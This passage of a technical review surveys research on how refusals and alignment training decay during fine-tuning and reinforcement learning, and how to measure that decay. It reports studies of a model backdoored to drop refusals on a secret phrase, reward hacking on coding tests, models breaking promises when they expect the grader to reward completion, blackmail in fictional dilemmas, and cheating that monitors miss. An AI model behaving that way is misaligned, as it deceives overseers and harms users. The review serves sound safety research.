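| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed | 41.9 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural | 35.1 | 60.6 |

Natural refusals led to safer models than fixed ones at both the start and the end, but they did not always fade more slowly. For Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 30 percentage points with natural refusals and 26 with fixed ones, so the better final result came entirely from a better start. Llama showed the clearest improvement in retention, with a rise of 26 points with natural refusals and 38 with fixed ones. By the end, all six models gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests.

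Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar conclusion from a theory of how fine-tuning changes a model's answers. In its simplest form, which ignores how learning from one example affects others, the theory contains a rebound term

R = −s Σᵢ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σᵢ bᵢ²

Here s is the probability that the model will give a safe answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of next token i among safe and unsafe answers, respectively. A negative R pushes the model away from safe answers. Suppose s is 0.9 and unsafe answers have ten equally likely first tokens. If every safe answer has the same first token, R is −0.89. If safe answers also have ten equally likely first tokens, R is only −0.08.

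Huang and colleagues tested the prediction with four sets of refusals, from a single template to a wide range of styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on narrower sets lost their refusals faster, whether the later data were harmful or ordinary Alpaca instructions. These results fit the theory, but they did not measure the two sides of the formula directly, because that is impractical in a large model.

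### Attention heads with a second job

Refusals might also weaken because the parts of the network that produce them have other functions. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied hallucination, where a model states something false. They disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured how this changed the probabilities of true answers, false answers, refusals and harmful answers. Some heads that contributed to false answers also contributed to refusals.

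If fine-tuning weakens those heads to make a model more accurate, refusals could suffer. The researchers found this trade-off when they pushed the model's internal activity towards truthfulness. A moderate push raised the model's score on a test of common misconceptions from 14.4% to 15.6% and ASR from 0.8% to 2.2%. A stronger push raised the test score to 20.2% and ASR to 27.9%. Tampering with 20 of the shared heads also sharply increased ASR, confirming that they matter for refusal.

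Harmless fine-tuning on common-sense questions raised the model's attack success rate from 0.77% to 9.23%. Fine-tuning that blocked changes to the refusal features in the shared heads left the rate at 0.58%. This is the best evidence that changes to those features contribute to the loss of refusals. It does not show that the features change because they overlap with hallucination, since blocking the same changes might help even if the heads had no other function.

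### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, make a broader claim. They compare a language model to a set of springs and argue that further training makes it return towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Their mathematical model treats training as compression of several datasets at once. When new data disturb the model, the change in its fit to each older dataset is inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

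(size of pretraining data) × (change in fit) ≈ (size of safety data) × (change in fit)

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data changes 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and the researchers name this assumption as its main theoretical limitation.

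In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, and the reverse. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when later checkpoints learned from earlier ones, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 against 0.1721). The loss might be lower only because the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable text.

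In another experiment, they trained models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall was quick at first and then levelled off, and the early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Since the second stage taught the opposite behaviour directly, the case for a pull towards pretraining rests on the speed and shape of the fall, not on the fall alone.

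Huang and colleagues found that the rebound works in both directions. Models they had fine-tuned to behave badly quickly returned to their starting behaviour when trained on harmless data. This still fits a return to an earlier state, but it means the rebound does not always make models less safe. In their formula, the rebound depends on the model's current behaviour and how narrow it is, and pretraining has no special role.

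### Which explanations fit together

Several of these explanations can be true at once because they describe different aspects of the same change. Stock refusals concentrate safety training on the opening words. The choice of the first word depends heavily on the last layers, where Guo and colleagues found the damaged route. Shared attention heads could be one place where fine-tuning interferes with that route.

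These explanations make different predictions about what would help. If shallowness were the main problem, refusals that begin later in an answer should survive better. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tested two such versions of its natural refusals. Both ended with more harmful answers than the basic version in all three models, though only slightly more in one of the Qwen comparisons. In Llama, the final rates of harmful answers were 81.4% and 79.5%, compared with 60.6% for the basic version, partly because the later-refusal versions started out less safe. Their rates rose less than the basic version's in Llama, so depth may slow the loss without producing a safer final model.

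The explanations also differ on whether additional safety training helps. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the safety of models with more of this training declined faster and further. Guo and colleagues gave Llama extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, and both versions reached an ASR of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ASR rose to 85.7% for the version trained on 256 safety examples and 59.6% for the version trained on about 10,000. More safety data helped here, perhaps because the later data were harmless and did not teach the opposite behaviour.

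Llama's attack success rate (ASR) rose to 7.6% after fine-tuning on school maths and to 30.9% after fine-tuning on summarising chats. A pull that depended only on the size of the datasets would not explain why the content of the new data matters so much. Shared components could explain it if learning to summarise changes more of the parts of the model that refusals depend on, but nobody has yet compared the tasks in that way.

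### Erased, or only unexpressed?

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to refuse, or may still have it but not use it. Researchers have used three kinds of test to find out which, and each can give misleading results.

**Whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests.** In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, a simple classifier used the model's internal state just before it answered to separate harmful requests from harmless ones with about 99.7% accuracy. But the accuracy was the same for the pretrained model, which had no safety training. The classifier may also have relied on differences in topic or phrasing, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The logit-lens result is more relevant because it shows a refusal signal in a model that had already stopped refusing.

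A model can also recognise harm in its own answer after it has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that opens an assistant's turn partway through an answer and reads the model's internal state at the marker. The signal that the text is harmful becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. It is much weaker in the answer's ordinary tokens, so a researcher who looked only at those could wrongly conclude that the model had stopped recognising harm.

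A small number of safety examples can restore refusals after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% with ten safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. In *Safety at One Shot*, training Llama for ten passes on a single well-chosen refusal reduced its ASR to 0% after each of the three harmless tasks, and even after harmful training had raised it to 95.5%. Performance on the harmless tasks hardly changed. GPT-4.1's ASR also returned to 0% with ten examples, the minimum the provider's system allowed.

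The single example reduced unsafe answers in the other models but didn't eliminate them. In the versions fine-tuned on chat summaries, it lowered Mistral's ASR from 45.2% to 18.5% and Qwen's from 33.9% to 10.3%. Both ended below their original rates of 23.6% and 12.1%, so the example taught some new refusals as well as restoring old ones.

Quick recovery is good evidence of a surviving ability only if a model without the earlier training would learn more slowly. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison by giving models different amounts of safety training, reversing it until the models' safety scores were close to the original baseline, and then repeating the safety training. Models with more of the original training recovered faster, even though all started the last stage with similar scores, so some trace of the first training had survived in the weights.

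Supplying the start of a refusal is an even quicker test because it changes no weights. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the fine-tuned Llama with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge behind refusals had survived. But a similar opening also worked on the pretrained Llama 2, which had never had safety training, so much of the effect could come from ordinary language ability. The gap between 34.9% and 2.1% is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the larger amount of safety training had a lasting effect beyond ordinary language ability.

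*Safety at One Shot* compares several repairs on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model whose attack success rate (ASR) had risen from 0% to 15.4%. One method reset some of the weights to their values before fine-tuning, which reduced ASR to 2.1%. This shows that the damage was confined enough to undo, but it can't show that the fine-tuned model still had the information that the reset brought back from the old checkpoint. Another method only removed weights that seemed harmful, which reduced ASR to 10.8%. That small improvement is better evidence that the model's ability to refuse was still there but hidden, because this method didn't restore any old weights.

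The results suggest that short, harmless fine-tuning leaves intact much of what a model needs to refuse, and mainly changes whether the model uses it. The evidence is weaker for long runs. After 5,000 examples, Guo and colleagues' models had also lost general knowledge, and repairing one of them lowered its score on a reading test by a further 10.6 points. Most of the experiments used models with seven or eight billion weights, and the researchers leave open whether much larger models behave the same way.

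In-context learning (ICL) seems much harder to recover than refusals. In the small Omniglot networks, it did not appear on ordinary data once the competing strategy, which already solved the task, had fully formed. Harmless fine-tuning, by contrast, does not teach a model a better way to handle harmful requests, and may only make compliance slightly more likely than refusal.

The two kinds of experiment are not quite equivalent, though, because researchers brought refusals back by adding examples that required them, whereas the Omniglot networks got more data that either strategy could solve. Networks with a ready-made second layer did learn ICL quickly from data that only ICL could solve. A fair test of recovery therefore needs data for which the missing behaviour is the only good solution.

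### Why easy recovery is not protection

Even if one example could repair a model, it will give harmful answers until someone repairs it. At an attack success rate of 30.9%, it complies with about 102 of the 330 test requests. The developer has to notice the problem first, even though scores on the new task may have improved. If the developer has published the weights, other people can keep using the unrepaired copy.

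Bad behaviour can come back easily too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave badly, corrected them with harmless data, and then trained them on the bad data again. Models that had received more of the bad training the first time relearned the behaviour faster. Two models with the same attack success rate can therefore differ in how much training it would take to make them unsafe.

A developer should put the same harmful requests to the model before fine-tuning, after it, and after any repair. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a repair that makes the model refuse everything would also produce an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* used XSTest, which contains 250 such harmless requests and 200 unsafe ones. The paper's model with natural refusals wrongly refused 9.6% of the harmless requests, and its model with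 fixed refusals wrongly refused 9.2%.

Even a low attack success rate can be misleading if the fine-tuning data come from someone the developer does not trust. In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals only when a request contained a secret phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% with it.

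## Test whether alignment survives reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning, most chat models go through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some of the model's own answers. The reward often depends on something narrow, such as whether a program passes its tests. A developer who has taught a model to be honest or to avoid harm needs to know whether those traits last through many training steps that don't reward them. The published results conflict, partly because researchers have used very different rewards.

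### Why RL changes what the reward ignores

Geodesic, a research organisation, uses a very simple model of RL to show how such changes can happen. For illustration, an AI model has three ways of dealing with a faulty program. Method A repairs the fault and warns the user about a remaining risk, method B makes the same repair without the warning, and method C fails. A working program earns 1 and a broken one earns 0, so the warning doesn't affect the reward.

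The model has a score θ for each method and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

It starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an average reward of 0.8. One step of the policy gradient, the basic rule behind much RL for language models, changes each score by

Δθᵢ = η pᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)

where Rᵢ is the method's reward, R̄ is the average reward and η is the learning rate, here 1.

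| Method | Probability | Reward | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (repair and warning) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.530 |
| B (repair only) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.306 |
| C (failure) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 | 0.164 |

A and B both earn the full reward throughout training, but the model tries A more often, so training reinforces A more often and A gains on B. If training continues in small steps, B first rises slightly, to about 31%, and then falls to 21% by the time A has reached 78% and C has fallen to 1%. If B were the method with the warning, the warning would be a transient behaviour.

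Geodesic proves that, in this model, the more common of two equally good methods always gains on the other, as long as a worse method exists and the steps are very small. Real training uses a limited sample of answers at each step, so chance also affects the result. When A and B start out equally likely, some runs end mostly with A and others mostly with B, depending on which one happened to be tried first. Larger batches and lower learning rates reduce this spread. Geodesic warns that the model doesn't prove that large language models behave the same way. It has only three actions and one task, whereas a language model uses the same weights for everything it does.

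The simple model also shows how RL could first strengthen honest work and then replace it. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the tests. Say that honest attempts succeed 80% of the time and hacks always succeed. A model that starts with 18% honest attempts, 2% hacks and 80% failures has an average reward of 0.164. The score for honest attempts rises by 0.114 and the score for hacks by only 0.017, so honest work spreads first. Once the model makes 90% honest attempts and 10% hacks, the average reward is 0.82. Honest attempts now earn less than the average, and their score falls by 0.018. (The starting probabilities are invented.)

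In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with few hacks similarly produced honest work first, then hacking after enough further training. A developer who tested the model during the honest phase would see nothing wrong with it.

### Traits that travel with success

A trait can also spread or fade because it tends to occur in successful answers or in failed ones. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait from one generation to the next:

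ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of the trait, and s is how strongly a particular answer shows it. ω is an answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. The first term, a covariance, is positive if training favours answers that have the trait. The second term matters only if the step can change how strongly the same answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait a judge can score from the text alone, such as flattery or a warning.

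The hotel could use the first term to look for trouble in advance. It wants its model to admit doubt, but the RL reward checks only whether a booking is correct. The model answers one difficult request 1,000 times, and half the answers are correct. It admits doubt in 20% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 30% overall. If a training step makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely, the new level is

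0.5 × 1.1 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.29

Admissions of doubt have dropped by one percentage point, although the reward never penalised them. To check whether these admissions are linked to reward, the hotel has to compare answers to the same request. RL changes the mix of answers to a request but not the mix of requests, so comparing easy requests with hard ones could suggest a link that would have no effect on training.

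Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion weights. They trained it on arithmetic questions with four answer options, and each prompt contained a hint such as "Another person suggested D". The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across the trained models. They then measured how much a wrong hint changed each model's answers on 512 fixed questions.

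After 100 training steps, the models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. A model that can't do a sum has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, so it earns more reward by copying a hint that is right half the time.

The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. However, calculating ω requires the model's probabilities before and after the step. The equation can therefore account for a change after it happens, but a developer who wants a forecast still has to guess which answers training will favour. It is also uninformative if no answer shows the trait, because this kind of RL can't select a behaviour that the model never produces.

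### Two experiments on a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave models some early alignment training and followed the effect through RL. They came to opposite conclusions.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained small models in Anthropic's Claude family, mainly on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. The documents resemble pretraining text more than sample conversations. In separate experiments, before RL, training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate at which a model resorted to blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65% to 19%.

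The researchers prepared four starting models for the RL experiment. One trained only on general examples of chat and tool use. The other three first trained on the constitutional documents, and then one trained on the same general examples, one on high-quality examples of harmless behaviour, and one on examples of answering questions about its own values. All four then went through RL on tasks that target harmlessness.

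The researchers tested the models throughout the run with dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent could gain something by misbehaving, questions about the constitution, and an automated assessment for many kinds of misconduct. The models that started out better aligned kept their lead, although the model without the documents also improved.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment on three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained the first copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action. It trained the second on the same number of documents in which the AIs choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped this stage. All three copies then went through fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

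On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. The first two models scored about the same on five of the seven tests of chat behaviour, and the model with the misaligned documents did better on one of the other two. On tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, the average scores of all three models did not differ significantly.

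| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Claude's own constitution and character | Fictional AIs that behave well or badly |
| Further fine-tuning | General examples, or examples of good conduct | Reasoning |
| RL tasks | Avoiding harm | Mathematics, coding, question answering |
| Safety training | In the RL itself | None |
| Tests | Agent dilemmas, constitution questions, automated assessment | Multiple-choice questions, chat, agent tasks |
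| Head start after RL | Kept | Mostly absent away from the documents |

Both experiments measured one model's lead over another, and a model can lose its lead even as its behaviour improves. For example, an aligned model could go from 60% to 85% during RL while its comparison model went from 40% to 85%. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during RL, even though the reward had nothing to do with alignment. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that good behaviour decays under RL, but better evidence that the documents had little lasting influence.

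The documents may never have had much influence on chat and agent behaviour. OpenAI describes its result partly as a failure to generalise beyond the kind of situation in the documents, so RL may have had little difference to erase. Models trained on either set of documents also behaved at least as well as the third copy on the chat tests. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, whichever action the fictional AIs took.

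The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement. The two experiments agree on blackmail, one of the few situations that both companies tested. It is the other exception in OpenAI's chat results, where the model with the aligned documents behaved better after RL.

The contribution of the RL tasks is less clear. Kutasov and colleagues chose tasks that reward good conduct, so their result does not show that the lead would survive a long run of RL on only mathematics and coding. They applied the same techniques to every released Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they also changed other parts of the training. A direct test would train Anthropic's four models on OpenAI's mathematics and coding tasks, and OpenAI's three models on the harmlessness tasks. Until someone does that, the difference in results could come from the documents, the fine-tuning, the reward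 or the models.

One earlier result suggests that RL on ordinary tasks need not erase alignment training. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims of their own) and found that further RL for capabilities weakened the effect only slightly.

### When the reward favours good behaviour

A developer can also put the desired behaviour into the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of an ordinary RL mixture with realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant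 improvement on the ten representative tests they tried, so the gain came from the reward, not the subject matter.

They then tried to undo the effect by fine-tuning the model to give bad medical advice. For comparison, they gave the same fine-tuning to a model that had not yet gone through RL. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall in the model without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
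|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model with beneficial-trait RL still learned to give worse medical advice, but much less of the damage spread to other subjects. However, the researchers acknowledge that they did not fine-tune a model that had received the same amount of ordinary RL, so any long RL run might have made the behaviour equally hard to remove. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) later incorrectly cited the result as a comparison between models with matched amounts of training.

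Jagadeesh and colleagues did use a matched model when they tested resistance to harmful prompts. An instruction to behave like a careless medical adviser lowered the matched model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144. The same instruction lowered the score of the model with beneficial-trait RL only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded equally well to an instruction to be careful. This shows that the rewarded traits can withstand a harmful prompt, but not whether they can withstand further training.

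The method may also depend on the model. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the main experiments with open models and their own data. They reproduced the improvements and the resistance to harmful prompts in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, but got much weaker results in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

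### When the reward works against the trained character

Khursheed and colleagues used the same open model to test what happens when RL rewards a model for breaking its own rules. They first taught it a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer six listed cheeses to six others, and favour America. The training combined synthetic documents, sample answers and RL. The last two rules had no practical purpose, but the original model rarely showed either preference, so it was easy to see how much of the training remained.

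In one experiment, the researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised them for answering the plainly worded versions. Over 60 steps, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82%. Models with the trained character reached 60% by step 60 and had nearly caught up by step 120. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the rise further, but the rate still reached 65%.

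A model trained on the constitution without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so that rule did not cause the slower start.

A second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The character-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks, and adding questions about the constitution to the training did not reduce the cheating. But on unrelated writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded on its number of grateful phrases, they still cheated about half as often as the original model, so some of the effect of character training survived RL.

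Of the two arbitrary preferences, the one for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of RL, while the one for America often eroded. It eroded even in runs that did not reward breaking any rule, and even when the constitution was still part of the reward. The researchers do not explain the difference. A developer should not take the survival of one trained trait as evidence that the others have survived, even if they all came from the same documents and the same training run.

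These results come from one moderately sized model, with only one character-training run for each version of the constitution. The researchers designed the rewards to oppose the rules far more directly than a developer normally would. They suggest that earlier studies found more persistence because the later RL in those studies did not reward the opposite behaviour.

Reminding the models of the constitution, either in the instructions or at the start of their reasoning, left the rate of harmful answers far above its original level. Supplying the start of a refusal had worked better on the chat models that lost refusals in harmless fine-tuning. The difference may be due to the kind of help given, but it would also make sense if harmless fine-tuning only disturbs refusals, whereas this RL taught the models that answering earns reward.

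### What earlier training leaves behind

Persistence is easier to study in small agents, because researchers can train many of them and control everything each one has learned. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had a second training stage with a different object, and each stage lasted 3 million steps. The researchers then placed the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first.

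Agents trained to seek a red diamond and then a black cross kept some attraction to features of the red diamond, even when those features no longer earned a reward. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and kept the agents from learning much about what was new in the second goal. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would learn less about black than one whose first goal had a different shape. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

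If language models behave similarly, a trait, good or bad, that helps earn the later reward should grow stronger, and one that has no effect on it may remain. The comparison is loose because these agents were small image-processing networks, and the second stage usually gave them no reason to avoid the first object.

Traits might also persist because RL makes only small changes inside a model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that RL changed the internal features of several language models slightly and gradually, mostly in late layers and in features related to formatting. Directly adjusting those features reproduced about 80% of the improvement from RL. RL of this kind seems mainly to bring out what a model can already do, which would leave much of its earlier training untouched. But small changes in the late layers could still do harm, because the damage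 appeared in those layers in the models that lost refusals during fine-tuning.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

A model can continue to behave well through RL but start doing so for a different reason. A model that is honest in every test may be following its developers' wishes, or it may be producing whatever is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores its answers. Its answers are the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards honesty.

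Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two at several checkpoints of an RL run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. At each checkpoint, they trained two copies of the model on different synthetic documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

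In one test, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After RL, the models' honesty depended much more on what they expected the grader to reward. The rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9% in models that expected a grader to reward honesty, but more than doubled in models that expected the opposite. A developer who tested only the first group would see the improvement and conclude that RL had made the model more trustworthy.

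Both sets of documents discuss honesty a great deal, which may account for part of each figure. At the early checkpoint, both versions lowered the rate to well below its level without any documents. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

The researchers saw a similar trend in programming style. The documents attributed one preference to the grader, such as double quotation marks, and the opposite one to users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. On average across 14 coding tests, the models followed the grader's preference increasingly often as RL went on. Their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so RL had not just made them more obedient in general. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend auditing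 checkpoints for this tendency to follow the grader during training instead of waiting until after release.

The rise may not occur in every RL run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL and did not find a rise. That was a small project on a different model, and the o3 run may have involved far more RL. Neither result shows how a released model behaves after safety training.

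The variety of the RL tasks could be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* describes a simple mathematical model in which an AI can solve each task either with a skill specific to that task or by working out what the grader wants. A spreadsheet trick helps only with spreadsheets, but working out what the grader wants can help on every task. If this second approach carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, and gives some advantage from the start, adding more kinds of task eventually makes it dominant, even if it was rare at first. The model assumes that getting better at one approach never helps with the other, an assumption its author calls unrealistic.

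Van der Weij and colleagues address the same question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the growth of a trait into separate, measurable training pressures. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, including reward-seeking, that work across many tasks.

When Kutasov and colleagues made their harmlessness tasks more varied, by adding descriptions of unused software tools and a wider range of instructions, models improved faster on the agent dilemmas. The two findings are compatible, because varied tasks favour any strategy that earns reward on all of them. A sincere habit of avoiding harm and a habit of pleasing the grader both do well on varied harmlessness tasks, and the developer can't tell from ordinary test scores which of them has grown.

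### Whether the written reasoning stays readable

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out why a model behaved well or badly. This works only if the reasoning stays informative during RL. The best evidence would come from measuring readability throughout a run, but the studies described here mostly compare models at one or two points.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found that beneficial-trait RL did not make a model harder to monitor than the same amount of ordinary RL did. Both models had gone through RL, so the comparison does not show whether RL itself had made them harder to monitor.

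In Højmark and colleagues' tests, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions must have occurred without such a mention. A developer who read only the reasoning would have underestimated how often the checkpoints acted this way.

Khursheed and colleagues found reasoning that was readable but misleading. After RL had taught the character-trained models to answer harmful requests, 92% of their harmful answers followed reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One such excuse was that a home-made blade is "just a small weapon". A monitor could look for these excuses as a sign that training is weakening the model's adherence to a rule.

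On one of two sets of coding tasks, all three monitoring models caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheating than of the original model's. The researchers think this is because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to recognise. A fall in detected cheating during RL could therefore mean that the model cheats less or that the monitor misses more, so a developer has to check a sample of the transcripts by other means, such as using tasks that nobody can pass honestly.

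## Track the behaviour and tell decay from noise

The first sign of a lost behaviour is usually a drop in a test score between two checkpoints. A score can also drop because of the choice of questions, randomness in the model's answers or a temporary swing. To tell lasting decay from these, the developer has to plan the measurements before training continues.

### The tracking procedure

1. Write a test on which the wanted strategy and its look-alikes give different answers. The altered breakfast sheets are one, and a test of refusals needs harmless requests that sound dangerous as well as harmful ones.
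2. Keep the test out of training, including paraphrases of it and any data that another model wrote from it.
3. Add control benchmarks that the next training data should not affect.
4. Decide in advance how far apart to test checkpoints and how large a drop will trigger action.
5. Retest after every training stage and every repair, with the same questions, judge and settings.

Control tests can reveal a fault in the testing itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points depending on which server ran it. If scores for refusals and school maths drop together, the developer should check the set-up before blaming the training data.

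A control run also helps identify why a behaviour faded. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied the share of harmful answers from none to all. Even when all the advice was correct, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, refused harmful requests less often after training, with a drop of 31 percentage points when its step-by-step reasoning was off. The test had only 35 requests, so the exact figure is uncertain. Without the run on correct advice alone, a developer might have blamed the harmful answers for the drop.

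A behaviour can disappear quickly, so checkpoint spacing matters. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared about eight checkpoints per run with models trained on secure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 with no significant misalignment, but its alignment then deteriorated sharply. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another. Checkpoints should therefore be closest together just after the data or objective changes, and timings from one run may not apply to the next.

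A developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the curve because repeated testing produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. A developer who picks the threshold afterwards can also explain away almost any drop.

### A fall from 96% to 91%

Suppose a model refuses 96% of 500 harmful requests at one checkpoint and 91% of another 500 at a later one. The standard error shows how much the difference would typically vary with other samples of requests:

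SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is 500, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Dividing the fall by the standard error gives a z of about 3.2. If the underlying refusal rate had not changed, a z beyond 2 in either direction would occur about once in 20 comparisons, and one beyond 3.2 about once in 700.

The later checkpoint is therefore almost certainly worse than the earlier one. But scores may also vary temporarily between checkpoints, say with a standard deviation of 3 points. This variation affects both checkpoints, so the standard error becomes √(1.6² + 3² + 3²), or about 4.5 points, and z drops to about 1.1. To check whether refusals have settled at a lower level, the developer can average five checkpoints on each side of the suspected change.

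| Comparison | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint per side, sampling error only | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| One per side, with 3 points of checkpoint variation | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Five per side, all independent | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Five per side, correlation of 0.5 within each side | 3.4 | 1.5 |

The third row assumes that each checkpoint's deviation is independent of the others. In fact, neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training and may be high or low together. If every pair on one side has correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k checkpoints is

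(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the checkpoint variation. With a correlation of 0.5, five checkpoints tell the developer only as much about this variation as 1.7 independent ones, and the evidence for a lasting decline becomes weak.

*Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) avoids treating the checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus as independent samples for this reason. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) ranks a model's layers by how much they matter to its output. The median correlation between rankings was 0.91 for adjacent checkpoints and 0.68 for checkpoints four apart. These correlations describe an internal property and don't give a value of ρ for refusals, but they do show that nearby checkpoints resemble each other most. Spacing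 the five checkpoints further apart should make them more independent, though it also delays the alarm.

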